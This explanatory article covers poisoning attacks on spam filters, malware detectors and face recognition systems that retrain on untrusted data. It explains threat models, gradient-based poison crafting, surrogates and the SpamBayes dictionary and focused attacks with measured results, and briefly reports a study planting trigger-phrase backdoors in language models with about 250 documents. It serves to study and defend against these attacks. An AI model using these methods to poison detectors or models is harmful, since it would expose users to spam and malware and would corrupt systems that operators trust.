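# Poisoning attacks on spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition systems that retrain on untrusted data

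## Why deployed detectors retrain on data from strangers

Spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition systems sort inputs into classes, such as wanted or unwanted mail, harmless or malicious files, and the right face or somebody else's. Most now rely on machine learning, in which a program learns the sorting rule from examples instead of following one written by an engineer. Many are also retrained after release, which means their operators update the model with some of the inputs the system has received since the last version, either by refitting the model fully or by making a small adjustment.

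Much of this new data comes from people the operator does not know, including attackers. An attacker who gets chosen examples or labels into the training data can change what the model learns, which security researchers call poisoning. In evasion, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and crafts an input that it misjudges. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) explains that operators normally keep a training set confidential and protect it from outsiders, but a detector that has to follow changing conditions may need to retrain on samples from its daily input, which untrusted people supply.

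Their survey names three kinds of system in this position. Spam filters keep advertisements, scams and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) out of the inbox. Malware classifiers sort program files into malicious and benign, ideally before anyone runs them. Adaptive face recognition systems compare a new image with a stored template of the user's face, and update the template over time so that a beard or ten years of aging does not lock the user out.

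### How a mail filter reaches a verdict

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes using measured properties called features. For a mail filter, these might be the words in a message, the server that sent it and the links inside. Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* lists some of the signals Gmail uses: the sender's network address and domain, whether bulk senders authenticate themselves, and what users do with the mail. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) lists features used to detect malware, including a file's name and size, how random its contents look, and what the program does when it runs in a simulated computer.

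To build the classifier, the operator needs examples with labels, each label recording whether that example counts as good or bad. In a simple design the training program gives every feature a weight, choosing the weights so that the results agree with the labels as often as possible. The filter then scores a new message by adding up

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and wᵢ is that feature's weight. If s reaches a decision threshold t, the message goes to the spam folder. Evasion works on the x's of a single message. Poisoning works on the w's, and so it can affect every message that comes later.

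Lowering the threshold t catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail, known as ham. Blocked ham is a false positive, and delivered spam is a false negative. The two errors may not be equally harmful, and the harm can depend on the type of message. In *The War Against Spam*, an early account from inside Google, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen argue for treating phishing more aggressively than advertising, because a successful phishing message can do severe harm while an unwanted advertisement is only annoying.

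### How fast an unretrained detector goes stale

A classifier works on new inputs only as far as they resemble the old ones. Concept drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in what marks them as good or bad, that makes an old model less accurate. In *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, a study of phishing detection, Fernando and Komninos (2026) express this distinction in terms of probability, where x is an input's features and y is its correct label. P(x) changes when, for example, a new kind of message becomes common but readers would still label it as before. If the same features now point to a different label, P(y|x) has changed. Taylor and colleagues give an example that fits the second case. Once mail providers began checking whether senders were authentic, spammers moved to reputable free mail services, whose messages pass those checks, so passing became weaker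 evidence that a message was honest.

Attackers deliberately cause drift in the data these detectors see, whereas in many other uses of machine learning drift is unintended. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites earlier research that found malware developers often submitted early versions of their programs to public scanning services, read the results, and changed the code until no scanner flagged it.

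Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, measured the damage on Android malware over more than a decade. They collected just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025 (leaving out 2015), trained four standard classifiers on apps from the first two years, and tested them on later years with no retraining. Their main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct; 100 is perfect. These are the averages for LightGBM, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees:

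| Apps tested | F1 score | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–14, held-out months | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three classifiers fell about as far. The detector misses most new malware while its false alarms become rarer, so an operator who watched only for complaints about blocked apps would notice nothing wrong. The averages hide a lot of variation, with scores recovering somewhat between 2019 and 2022 before falling again, so a model's age is a poor predictor of how badly it will do in a given year. On an older collection of Android apps, the same method's score dropped from 86.0 to 66.8 within a year and then stayed roughly level.

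Harmless software changes too, and a detector can wrongly flag it as malware. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a classifier on the raw bytes of Windows files but withheld all the benign programs from one set of development tools. The classifier flagged 0.09% of benign files from tools it had met in training and 29.9% of those from the withheld set. The experiment tested unfamiliar files, not change over time, and a second classifier, which used structural features of the files, still performed well. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a study of spam filters for text messages, reports that traditional models caught a far smaller share of spam when tested on newer data. A language model that the researchers had adjusted with a small number of examples kept a higher detection rate.

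Operators may not need to retrain constantly. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared three approaches on 23,190 samples from five Android malware families, ordered by date and split into batches of 50. The approaches were a model that never changed, a new model for every batch, and a new model only when a statistical test showed that the incoming files had shifted. Retraining only after a detected shift was nearly as accurate as constant retraining and required fewer models, and both were much more accurate than the unchanged model. The task was easier than real detection because the classifiers only had to tell one malware family from another. The researchers also tuned each model on its own test data, which they describe as giving an upper bound. The drift test needs no labels, but the retraining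 does, and a person or an automated system has to supply them.

### The retraining loop, and where an outsider can reach it

The loop begins when an input arrives. Anyone who knows an email address can send mail to it. Microsoft's antivirus program can automatically send the company copies of suspicious files from customers' computers. During the 2018 outbreak of Emotet, a program that steals banking details, Microsoft received a copy less than a minute after the first computer encountered it. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, point out that defenders also draw recent samples from shared platforms to which any user can upload. At this stage, outsiders fully control the content of what they send and partly control how much arrives and when.

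Next the current model scores the input. The outsider cannot interfere with the calculation but can often see the result and learn from it. Taylor and colleagues mention that spammers regularly test whether their messages get through. They give this as a reason not to sort users' spam folders by score, which would show a spammer how close each message had come to getting through. According to Microsoft, an attacker can repeatedly test the models that run on a personal computer without the company knowing, but has to contact Microsoft's servers to test the larger models there, so the company can see those attempts and react.

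The system then records information about the input. Google's early system kept running counts of spam and legitimate mail for each sending address and domain. In Microsoft's design, a computer sent the central service a detailed description of a file when the local model gave it a high probability of being malicious. The verdict therefore partly determines what the operator sees later, and an outsider who can predict verdicts has some influence over that too.

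After storage comes the label, the step with the most variation between systems, which the next part takes up separately.

Operators seldom want to train on everything they have stored. *How AI can help prevent 'catastrophic forgetting' of malware data*, a BetaNews report on research at the security company Sophos, explains that training on every sample slows down updates, while training on only selected ones risks a model that loses older patterns. One common answer is to pick the inputs least like the existing training data, since the model is most likely to be wrong about those. Yang and colleagues modelled a defender who selects files this way. In most of their experiments, the defender could inspect 500 files from a month's intake of 4,103 in one dataset and 6,212 in the other, or about one in eight and one in twelve. An attacker can exploit such a rule by making a file look unusual,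 to improve its chance of entering the training set, or ordinary, to improve its chance of avoiding the analyst.

Once training starts, an outsider can affect the model only through examples already in the training data. The influence of those examples depends on the other data the operator trains on. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the defender adds the selected files to the original training set and retrains from scratch, so the old data dilutes the new. An operator who only updates the current model on the latest batch would probably give the new examples more weight.

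The operator tests the new version before releasing it. Google has said that it monitors the training of its spam models and evaluates how useful new ones are. *Building a System to Automatically Retrain and Launch Models*, from the email security company Abnormal AI, describes software that automates most of the work of training, evaluating and launching the company's models. Such tests can stop a version that has become clearly worse, but they are weaker against poisoning if the test examples come from the same traffic and label source as the training examples. The attacker's material is then in both the training and test sets, and the new version scores higher for reproducing it.

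After release, the new model starts scoring live input, the attacker can start testing it, and the cycle repeats. If the model's own predictions help determine the labels, a mistake it learned in one round can become training data for the next.

### Who decides what counts as bad

Mail services get many of their labels from users. Taylor and colleagues describe the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons as a main source for Google's learning systems, and most of the trouble they report comes from people who never press them. If 40 of 100 recipients report a new kind of spam and the operator treats silence as approval, 60 copies enter the training set as legitimate mail. The problem is worse in the spam folder, because many users rarely look there and so don't report messages that were wrongly blocked. To reduce the problem, Google used rules of thumb to choose training messages. Kumaran nevertheless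 calls user reports key to Gmail's filtering. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, says that a new language model at Gmail reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before.

Expert analysts give better labels but take longer. Cloudflare, which sells email protection to companies, says that customers send in messages its filter missed, and that its analysts examine these messages and use them to update the models. Customers can also ask Cloudflare to change the verdict on a particular message. The standard arrangement in malware research is active learning, in which experts label selected new samples at intervals and the operator retrains the classifier on them. These labels tend to come late, and *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) gives the delay as a reason why an operator can rarely spot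 drift just by watching the error rate.

A cheaper way to label files is to use the verdicts of other detectors. Haque and colleagues labelled their million apps with VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus programs and counts how many flag it. They called an app benign if no program flagged it and malicious if at least four did. They discarded apps flagged by one to three programs, so the data leaves out the cases where a few programs disagree with the rest. Mistakes that the antivirus companies share also become part of the data.

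Finally, the model can label its own training data. *ADAPT* (2025), a method for malware detection, uses the model's predictions on new files as labels, a technique called pseudo-labelling, so the model can adapt to drift without waiting for experts to label them. Google's sender reputations partly worked this way too, since they were based on counts of automatic verdicts as well as users' clicks.

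These last two sources can be hard to tell apart inside a single product. SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, combines fixed rules with a component that learns from examples. With its default settings for automatic learning, a message that scores below 0.1 becomes a training example of ham and one that scores above 12 an example of spam, with no user involved. This score excludes the learning component's own output, so in effect the fixed rules train the learning component, although from outside the filter appears to train itself. Excluding that output stops the learning component from reinforcing its own errors, but a message written to score low on the rules still enters the training data as ham.

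### Why operators cannot stay with data they trust

An operator could in principle avoid all this by training only on examples from known sources, with labels checked by its own staff. The first difficulty is that new attacks appear first in live traffic. The Emotet campaign of February 2018 reached its first target, a customer in North Carolina, at 12:46 a.m. and targeted over a thousand more in the next half hour. Microsoft's existing models happened to catch it. When models miss a new attack, the earliest examples of it are on the victims' machines. For email, Taylor and colleagues write that the source and content of a determined phishing campaign can change hourly, and conclude that a useful learning method must adapt quickly from fairly few samples.

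The second difficulty is volume. Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Limitations of Machine Learning for Malware Detection Under Concept Drift*, cite a figure of 1.5 million new malware samples reported per day. Google says that Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, scans over 350 billion apps daily and in 2025 found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google's own store. That is about 74,000 a day, not counting the harmless apps that would also need checking. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users. Analysts can review only a small fraction of all this material, and they have to draw that fraction from the same untrusted data.

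Third, the right answer can depend on the person. Some people want a shop's weekly newsletter and others consider it spam, which is why Google adapts its protection to each user. A central collection of clean, trusted mail cannot settle such cases, because only the recipients know whether they want the newsletter. Personal filters such as SpamBayes go further and learn from one person's mailbox. Face recognition depends most on the individual, because other people's photographs cannot show how a user's face has changed since enrolment.

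Operators are more open about retraining their detectors than about how often they do it. In 2018, Microsoft said its antivirus service ran around 30 models on its servers and updated most of them daily. Google publicly emphasizes that Gmail adapts quickly but doesn't give an interval, and SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that its Android protections learn from each app submitted for review. SpamAssassin has no set interval when automatic learning is on, because it trains on each qualifying message while scanning it.

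## What an attacker knows and controls at first training and at retraining

Attackers poison detectors for different reasons, such as getting their own spam delivered or blocking a competitor's mail. *The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) provides the usual classification of such attacks, which has three axes. In Xiong and colleagues' summary of the scheme, influence separates causative attacks from exploratory ones, which are older names for poisoning and evasion. Violation separates integrity attacks, which get bad inputs accepted, from availability attacks, which cause enough false alarms to make the system useless. Specificity separates targeted attacks, aimed at particular inputs or victims, from indiscriminate ones.

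For someone poisoning a spam filter, the last two axes give four possible aims:

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity | The filter learns to deliver one spammer's messages | The filter learns to deliver spam in general |
| Availability | The filter learns to block mail from one company | The filter blocks so much ham that its user gives up on it |

Later writers use some of these words differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an availability attack as one that keeps people from getting reliable service. It includes the poisoning of a detector for industrial equipment so that a later attack goes unnoticed, which Barreno and colleagues would call an integrity attack. Some researchers also use "targeted" for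 any attack that aims at a specific wrong answer. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) calls this idea error specificity. It makes no difference for a spam filter, which has only one wrong answer for each message, but it matters in face recognition, where an attacker may want to be mistaken for a particular colleague or for anyone at all.

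### Knowledge, access, labels, feedback and timing

The three axes describe an attack's effect but little of what the attacker needs to carry it out. At least five things matter, and an attacker can have any of them without the others.

Muñoz-González and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A white-box attacker knows all four, while a black-box attacker knows none of them exactly and at most sees some of the model's outputs. Many studies assume an attacker in between, often called gray-box, who knows the features and the algorithm but not the data. Even a black-box attacker can make good guesses. Xiong and colleagues point out that anyone can tell that a system for reading road signs learns from pictures of road signs, and an outsider can likewise guess that a mail filter looks at the words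 in a message.

Access to the training data can mean reading it, adding to it or altering existing examples. Reading it increases the attacker's knowledge but does not change the model. A stranger who sends mail to a spam filter can often add examples but normally cannot edit or delete anyone else's, so the filter still learns from legitimate mail alongside the poison.

Many attacks require control of the labels as well as the data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov acknowledge in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) that this is an important practical limitation of their method. An attacker can send any message to a spam filter's users but cannot guarantee that they will label it as the attack requires. The attacker then has to fool whoever labels the messages, or find examples that do damage even with correct labels, which is called clean-label poisoning. Some services let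 outsiders influence labels directly. PDFrate, an online scanner for malicious PDF files, allowed users to confirm or dispute its verdicts, and Muñoz-González and colleagues note that a malicious user could gradually poison it with false feedback.

Feedback is whatever the attacker can observe of the system's decisions, from whether a message arrived to a numerical confidence score. With enough feedback, an attacker can learn about the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe model extraction, in which an attacker submits many inputs and uses the outputs to build a copy. They cite research showing that an exact copy is impossible, but an attacker can build one that performs similarly, often to prepare for a stronger attack. Someone poisoning the first version of a model cannot do any of this, because there is no released model to query.

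Timing also determines how many attempts the attacker gets. Poison in the first training set has to work without a trial run. At retraining, the attacker can submit some examples, wait for the next version and adjust based on what changed. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because it requires some control over training, but they list three documented targets: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal scanning service. In all three cases, the attackers acted after release and relied on the system to keep updating. Three incidents are too few to establish a pattern, and poison in a first training set may be harder to notice.

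### Does an attacker at retraining know less?

Xiong and colleagues link what an attacker knows to when the attack happens. At first training, they write, poisoning can be a white-box attack, but the attacker has limited access to the data, which the operator guards. At retraining, the attacker can supply poisoned data through the ordinary inputs but "lacks the essential knowledge about the trained model", so the attack is black-box. Their three examples of systems that retrain come from a 2018 survey by Liu and colleagues.

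Anyone who can alter a confidential training set is probably an employee or an intruder, and may well be able to read the code too. A stranger who sends mail through a spam filter usually learns only whether the mail was delivered.

The objection is that what an attacker knows does not depend on whether the model is being trained for the first time or retrained. SpamAssassin's code is public, so an attacker can study its features and learning algorithm however often a particular copy retrains. The attacker still lacks the mail that copy learned from, which makes this a gray-box case. An attacker may also be able to poison a first training set while knowing very little about the model. Xiong and colleagues themselves describe someone who puts poisoned images online and waits for a program to collect them, with no inside access to the collection or the labelling. The phrase "trained model"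 is also a problem, because no such model exists at first training, and even the best-informed attacker has to predict its weights from the data and the algorithm.

The summary table by Xiong and colleagues does not follow the division either. It puts several kinds of poisoning, including label flipping and backdoors, under a single stage, "(re-)training", and lists the attacker's knowledge as white-box. It also includes a gradual attack on network monitors that refit themselves to recent traffic, which only makes sense as an attack on retraining. The table and the text may differ because researchers often give their attacker full knowledge to find the worst case, whereas the text describes what an outsider is likely to know. If so, the claim is a generalization about who tends to attack at each stage, and it can be tested by looking at what attackers needed to know in particular systems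 that retrain.

In their NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks separately by stage, goals, capabilities (what the attacker controls) and knowledge, and they cite poisoning attacks in white-box, gray-box and black-box settings. They class the 2008 attack on SpamBayes as white-box, although that filter retrains on the mail it receives. Their scheme has only two stages, training and deployment, so retraining has no separate category. An input that someone sends to a running system and the operator later trains on belongs partly to both stages.

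NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on November 9, 2026, with comments due by December 18. The draft again lists life cycle stage separately from the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, so it still allows for an attacker who knows a lot at retraining and one who knows little at first training. It shifts the focus to agentic systems, which are AI systems that take actions to complete a task, and adds an index for attacks on them.

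### What a white-box attacker calculates

To see how poisoning works, suppose a simple filter gives each message a single score and sets its threshold halfway between the average ham score and the average spam score in its training set. If the training set has 100 ham messages averaging 2 and 100 spam messages averaging 8, the threshold is 5, and a ham message that scores 4.8 gets through.

Now an attacker adds ten messages that score 0 but are labeled spam. The spam average falls to 800/110, or 7.27, and the threshold falls to 4.64, so the filter blocks the ham message. If the operator keeps only five of the ten, the threshold is 4.81 and the message still passes, but keeping six would be enough to block it.

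This attack is much weaker if the messages are labelled correctly. All ten would then lower the ham average instead, and the threshold would fall only to 4.91. To block the message that scores 4.8, the attacker would need 25 correctly labelled messages, compared with six mislabelled ones.

In this filter it is obvious which poison works best, because a lower score always moves the threshold further. Real models have many weights that depend on one another, and finding good poison is an optimization problem with two levels. Let T be the clean training data, P the attacker's poison and V a separate set of clean examples that the attacker uses to measure the damage. The loss L is a number that grows as a model's answers get worse. The attacker then has to

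choose P to maximize L(V, w*),

where w* is the set of weights w that minimizes L(T ∪ P, w).

The lower line represents ordinary training on the clean and poisoned data together. The upper line represents the attacker's choice of poison, knowing that the operator will train on it. To cause a particular mistake, the attacker can use nearly the same formula. Muñoz-González and colleagues relabel the examples in V with the wrong answers the attacker wants, then minimize the loss on them.

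This is naturally a white-box attack, because the attacker needs the training data, the features and the learning algorithm to work out w*. Even with all three, testing candidate poison examples one by one would take a lot of computation, because the attacker would have to retrain the model for each one. Researchers instead calculate a gradient, the direction in which a small change to a poison example increases the loss fastest. The hard part is working out how the trained weights change when the poison example changes.

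### Gradient attacks in 2012 and 2017

Biggio and colleagues solved this for support vector machines, then a very popular type of classifier. A support vector machine puts its boundary as far as it can from the nearest examples of each class, so the examples close to the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, determine where it goes. As long as the same examples determine the boundary, it shifts smoothly when the poison moves, and the researchers derived a formula for the shift. Their procedure copies an example from one class, flips its label, then moves it in small steps along the gradient, updating the classifier after each step, until the loss stops rising.

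They tested the attack on a classifier trained on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell two digits apart. In the runs they show in detail, a single poison image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than flipping an image's label without changing the image. The attack gradually made the poison image look more like the other digit, for example by straightening the foot of a 7 when the other digit was a 1. As they added more poison images, the average error over repeated runs kept rising, though results varied a lot between runs.

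The attacker in these experiments knew the algorithm and the training data, and chose the labels. Biggio and colleagues call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic and present the result as a worst case. They also leave open how to turn the feature values the method produces into a real input. This matters more for email than for images of digits, where the feature values are the pixels themselves. To attack a spam filter, the attacker would have to write a message that the filter converts into the feature values the method chose, and such a message may be hard to find.

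Their approach did not extend to neural networks, which learn by adjusting layers of weights. It required the attacker to train the model to an almost exact optimum and then solve equations, which takes computing time that grows with the cube of the number of weights. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided both requirements with back-gradient optimization, which runs training for a limited number of steps and then reverses them, calculating how the poison affected each one. It recomputes the earlier weights as it goes back, so it does not have to store them all.

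They tested the attack on a public collection of 4,601 emails, each described by the presence or absence of 54 words. An attacker who fully knew the system and controlled 15% of the training data could raise the error rate of two linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the filter described earlier does, to as much as 30%. The error rate of a small neural network rose to as much as 25%. On a set of ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) and harmless programs, the neural network seemed to be as vulnerable as the linear models. For a linear model that recognized all ten digits, poison making up less than 6% of the training data almost doubled the error rate.

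The training sets were again small, with only 100 examples for the email and ransomware tests. The attack had made it possible to target deep networks, but it was weakest against them. When the researchers added ten poison images to the 1,000 training images for a deep network with more than 450,000 weights, the error rate barely changed. Ten poison images calculated for a linear model on the same task raised that model's error from 2% to 4.3%. Ten images are about 1% of the data, so this result does not show that deep networks are safe from larger amounts.

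### How a surrogate replaces missing knowledge

An attacker who cannot see the target can train a substitute model, called a surrogate, on data from a similar source, such as a public collection of spam. If the real system returns its verdicts, the attacker can use them as labels. The attacker then solves the two-level problem for the surrogate and sends the resulting poison to the real system. This works to the extent that the poison transfers, meaning that examples built to damage one model also damage another. Two models trained for the same task often learn similar boundaries, so an example that shifts one model's boundary has a reasonable chance of shifting the other's.

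Muñoz-González and colleagues used the email and ransomware data to test whether poison calculated for one model also harms others. Poison calculated for one linear classifier was about as harmful to the other, and it did less but still noticeable damage to the neural network. Poison calculated for the neural network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. An attacker who has to guess the target model might therefore do better with a simple surrogate, at least for small models like these.

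However, these attackers had the target's exact training data. The only knowledge they did without when crafting the poison was the target's learning algorithm. A sender who has never seen the mailbox that a spam filter learned from is in a weaker position, but this experiment does not show how much weaker. Work on face recognition has compared the same attack with and without knowledge of the model. Retraining probably complicates the attack further, since the target changes with each new version and a surrogate built to match an old version becomes less accurate.

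Some attacks, such as label flipping, need no surrogate. The attacker just submits examples with wrong labels. Vassilev and colleagues call this a simple black-box strategy but warn that it may take a large percentage of poison to degrade a model's overall performance. In the digit experiment, randomly mislabelled images raised the linear model's error only from 2% to 2.1%, while the same number of calculated ones raised it to 4.3%. An attacker who lacks the knowledge to calculate poison can sometimes make up for it by submitting more examples.

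### Why the number of examples matters as well as their share

Studies usually report the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that came from the attacker. This rate is the right measure for the simple filter with the moving threshold. When the training set held 200 honest messages, six mislabelled ones were enough, about 3% of the total. With 2,000 honest messages the attacker would need 53, still close to 3%. Every honest message pulls the averages back toward their old values, so the number of messages the attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the training set.

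A poisoning rate alone is a poor measure of the resources an attack requires. Reaching 3% of one person's mailbox may take a few dozen messages, while 3% of a large mail provider's training data could take millions. A high success rate in an experiment with 100 training examples is therefore weak evidence about attacks on a provider of that size. The attacker also spends resources on every example it sends, but only those the operator keeps have any effect, as the difference between ten and five poison messages showed.

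For some attacks, the rate can be a misleading measure of danger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so that a chosen phrase in the input made them produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A likely reason is that the chosen phrase almost never appears in ordinary text, so more clean documents don't weaken what the model has learned about it. The figure of 250 applies to one type of backdoor in language models and should not be carried over to spam filters, but the result means that an operator cannot dismiss an attack just because the poison is a tiny fraction of the data.

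At retraining, the poisoning rate depends on which data the operator uses. Suppose 50 of the 500 files in a monthly batch are poisoned, and the operator adds the batch to an archive of 50,000. The poisoning rate is about 0.1% if the operator refits the model on the full archive, but 10% if the operator only updates the current model on the new batch.

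## SpamBayes, retrained on the mail it receives

SpamBayes is an open-source mail filter that learns to recognize spam from the messages its user receives. It had more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that a stranger could make it useless by sending mail to its user. In most earlier attacks on spam filters, known as evasion, spammers reworded messages to get them delivered. The 2008 attack instead changed the filter itself, with the aim of making it block legitimate mail, or ham.

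An attacker might want SpamBayes to hide real mail for two reasons. A person whose filter keeps doing this will probably switch it off and then see all the spam. A company bidding for a contract might also want to keep a competitor's offer from reaching the customer.

The researchers chose SpamBayes partly because it relies on machine learning alone. BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use almost the same method and differ mainly in how they split a message into words. The attacks should therefore work on them too, although SpamAssassin's fixed rules may limit the damage.

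### What the attacker can send

The researchers imagine an organization that filters mail for many users, trains one filter on everything they receive, and retrains it regularly, perhaps once a week. They assume that the attacker can send mail that the victim will use for training, which they call the contamination assumption. They also assume that the attacker can write the body of each message but not the headers, which record details such as the sender and the route, and that attack messages always enter the training set as spam.

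The second limit makes the attack more realistic. Unsolicited mail from a stranger is spam, so a user who labels every message carefully will give the attack messages the label the attacker wants. The attack is therefore a form of clean-label poisoning, which better labelling does not prevent.

If an operator retrains on all incoming mail, the attack messages enter the training set automatically. Retraining only on the filter's mistakes makes the attack harder, because an attack message must first fool the current filter. The researchers think an attacker could write messages that both fool the current filter and poison the retrained one, but they did not test this. They also did not account for users who look through the training mail and delete anything odd.

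### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include pieces of links and headers. It records whether a token is present and ignores how often it occurs, so repeating a word within one message has no effect. Each token w gets a raw score

P(w) = a / (a + b),

where a is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain w, and b is the share of ham messages that contain it. A score of 0 means the token has appeared only in ham, and 1 means only in spam.

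Raw scores are unreliable for rare tokens, so SpamBayes smooths them toward a neutral value:

f(w) = (s·x + n·P(w)) / (s + n).

Here n is the number of training messages that contain w, x is the neutral value and s is the weight given to x. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a doctoral thesis that repeats and extends the 2008 experiments, gives the defaults as x = 0.5 and s = 1. With these defaults, a word seen once, in a spam message, has a raw score of 1 but a smoothed score of 0.75.

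To judge a new message, the filter takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a statistical technique for pooling independent pieces of evidence. For m tokens, the calculation is

S = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(w))

H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + S − H) / 2,

where χ² is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. S is close to 1 when the tokens point to spam, and H is close to 1 when they point to ham. By default, the filter labels the message ham if I is at most 0.15 and spam if I is above 0.9. Anything in between gets the label "unsure".

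Nelson and colleagues consider ham labelled unsure nearly as bad as ham labelled spam. If unsure messages go into a separate folder, the user has to search it for real mail. If they stay in the inbox, the user has to read past the spam, so a filter that labelled everything unsure would save no time.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in 20 ham messages and one spam message. Without smoothing, its score is 0.0002 / (0.0002 + 0.004), or 0.05, which is strong evidence of ham. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, and the operator retrains on them as spam. The word now appears in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, which raises its score to 0.83.

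The same 101 messages have very different effects on rarer and commoner words:

| Training messages containing the word | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ham, 0 spam | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 20 ham, 1 spam | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 ham, 200 spam | 0.17 | 0.23 |

A common word appears in so many training emails besides the attacker's that the attack barely changes its score. The scores of rare words are easy to change, and these words include the names of colleagues, products and projects that help a filter recognize someone's legitimate mail.

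If a message's only significant tokens are ten words like the one in the middle row, the attack raises its combined score from almost 0 to 0.99, and the filter labels it spam. If the attack messages contained only five of the ten words, the score is about 0.24 and the filter labels the message unsure. A partly successful attack therefore tends to produce unsure labels.

### Dictionary and focused attacks

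In a dictionary attack, the attacker fills each message with a huge list of words likely to appear in legitimate mail. After retraining, the filter treats these words as stronger evidence of spam, so legitimate messages that use them get higher spam scores. Under the three-axis taxonomy, this is an indiscriminate availability attack. The researchers tried two lists: the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary, and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They also simulated an ideal attack containing every possible token, which nobody could send in practice.

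A focused attack targets a particular message that the attacker expects, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words that will probably appear in it, including the names of the company, its staff and its products. Bids often follow a template, which makes the words easier to guess.

According to Nelson and colleagues, adding words never weakens either attack, for two reasons. First, a word's score depends only on the messages that contain it and on the total numbers of ham and spam, so adding a second word to an attack message does not change the message's effect on the first word's score. Second, raising a word's score never lowers a future message's combined score. The best attack on an unknown message therefore contains every word, while the best compact attack on a known message contains only that message's words. The attacker can also disguise a focused attack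 by padding it with unrelated text, without weakening it.

In the thesis, Nelson found exceptions to both parts of this argument. SpamBayes scores tokens as if ham and spam were equally common, so when spam far outnumbers ham, including a word in an attack message can give that word a lower score than leaving it out. With the default settings, this requires more than seven times as much spam as ham for a single attack message, and a larger imbalance for several. None of the experiments had such an imbalance. The limit of 150 tokens can also occasionally make the combined score fall when one word's score rises. "Never" is therefore slightly too strong, but an attacker could safely ignore the exceptions.

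The scores of words the attacker leaves out fall slightly, because each attack message adds to the total amount of spam and so reduces the share of spam that contains those words. In the earlier example, the score of 0.048 would fall to 0.047. This hardly offsets the rise in the scores of the words the attacker includes, so a focused attack can succeed even when most of the guesses are wrong.

Neither attacker needs to see the victim's filter. The dictionary attacker only needs to know that the filter learns from words and which language the victim uses. The focused attacker needs information about a future email, which comes from knowing the victim's business rather than the model. Vassilev and colleagues label this attack white-box. That label therefore fits the researchers, who used the public algorithm to work out the best attack, better than it fits a sender who never sees the training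 mail or the token scores.

### How much ham the filter lost

Nelson and colleagues tested the attacks on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages based on email from the energy company Enron. For the dictionary attacks, they drew mailboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and used ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the mail into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They added growing numbers of attack messages to the training mail and measured how much ham the filter got wrong.

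With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet list made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of ham. The thesis reports almost the same figure and adds a shorter list:

| Contents of each attack message | Ham misclassified at 1% poisoning |
| --- | --- |
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent Usenet words | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent Usenet words | 19% |
| 98,568 Aspell dictionary words | 18% |

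The Usenet lists did better than the Aspell list because they include slang and common misspellings. Only about 16,100 of the Aspell words appear in the TREC mail, compared with about 26,600 of the 90,000 Usenet words. By choosing words well, the attacker could match the Aspell result with a list a quarter as long. Changing the mailbox to 2,000 messages, three-quarters of them spam, made little difference when the poisoning rate stayed the same.

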